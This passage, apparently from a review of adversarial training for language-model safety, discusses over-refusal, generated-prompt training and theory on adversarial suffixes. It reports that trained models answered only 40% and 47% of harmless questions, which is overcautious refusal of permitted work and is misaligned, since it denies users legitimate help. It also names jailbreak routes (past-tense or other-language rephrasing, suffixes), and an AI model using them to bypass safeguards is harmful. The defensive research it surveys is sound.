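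But the Llama-3 version answered only 40% of the harmless questions and the larger Qwen model 47%, compared with 98% or more before training. The sample was also small, and six successes out of 40 requests are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 29%. The method's developers ran a fixed set of attacks themselves, whereas PGD training gained its reputation because it held up against years of attacks by outsiders.

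Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to training sets that cover too few ways of asking, so a model may refuse a request but answer it when it is rephrased in the past tense or in another language. Their remedy is to train on generated data, much like the synthetic images that raised the CIFAR-10 record. A text generator works backwards from a harmful answer to propose 1,000 prompts that might lead to it, and they keep the 16 most effective for embedding-space training. They report considerably higher robustness than earlier methods on 100 requests. They also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on real ones if the generator is faithful enough, though nobody can measure how faithful it is to every prompt a person might write.

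According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025, through analysis and experiments, that training on adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens added after the request) protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. Doubling the length used in training would then protect against suffixes about four times as long. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a much simplified model with a linear embedding to study why training on embedding attacks prepares a model for real prompts. These results apply to attackers with a stated limit, which is the kind of problem Rando and colleagues want the field to work on, but not to a user who rewrites the whole request.
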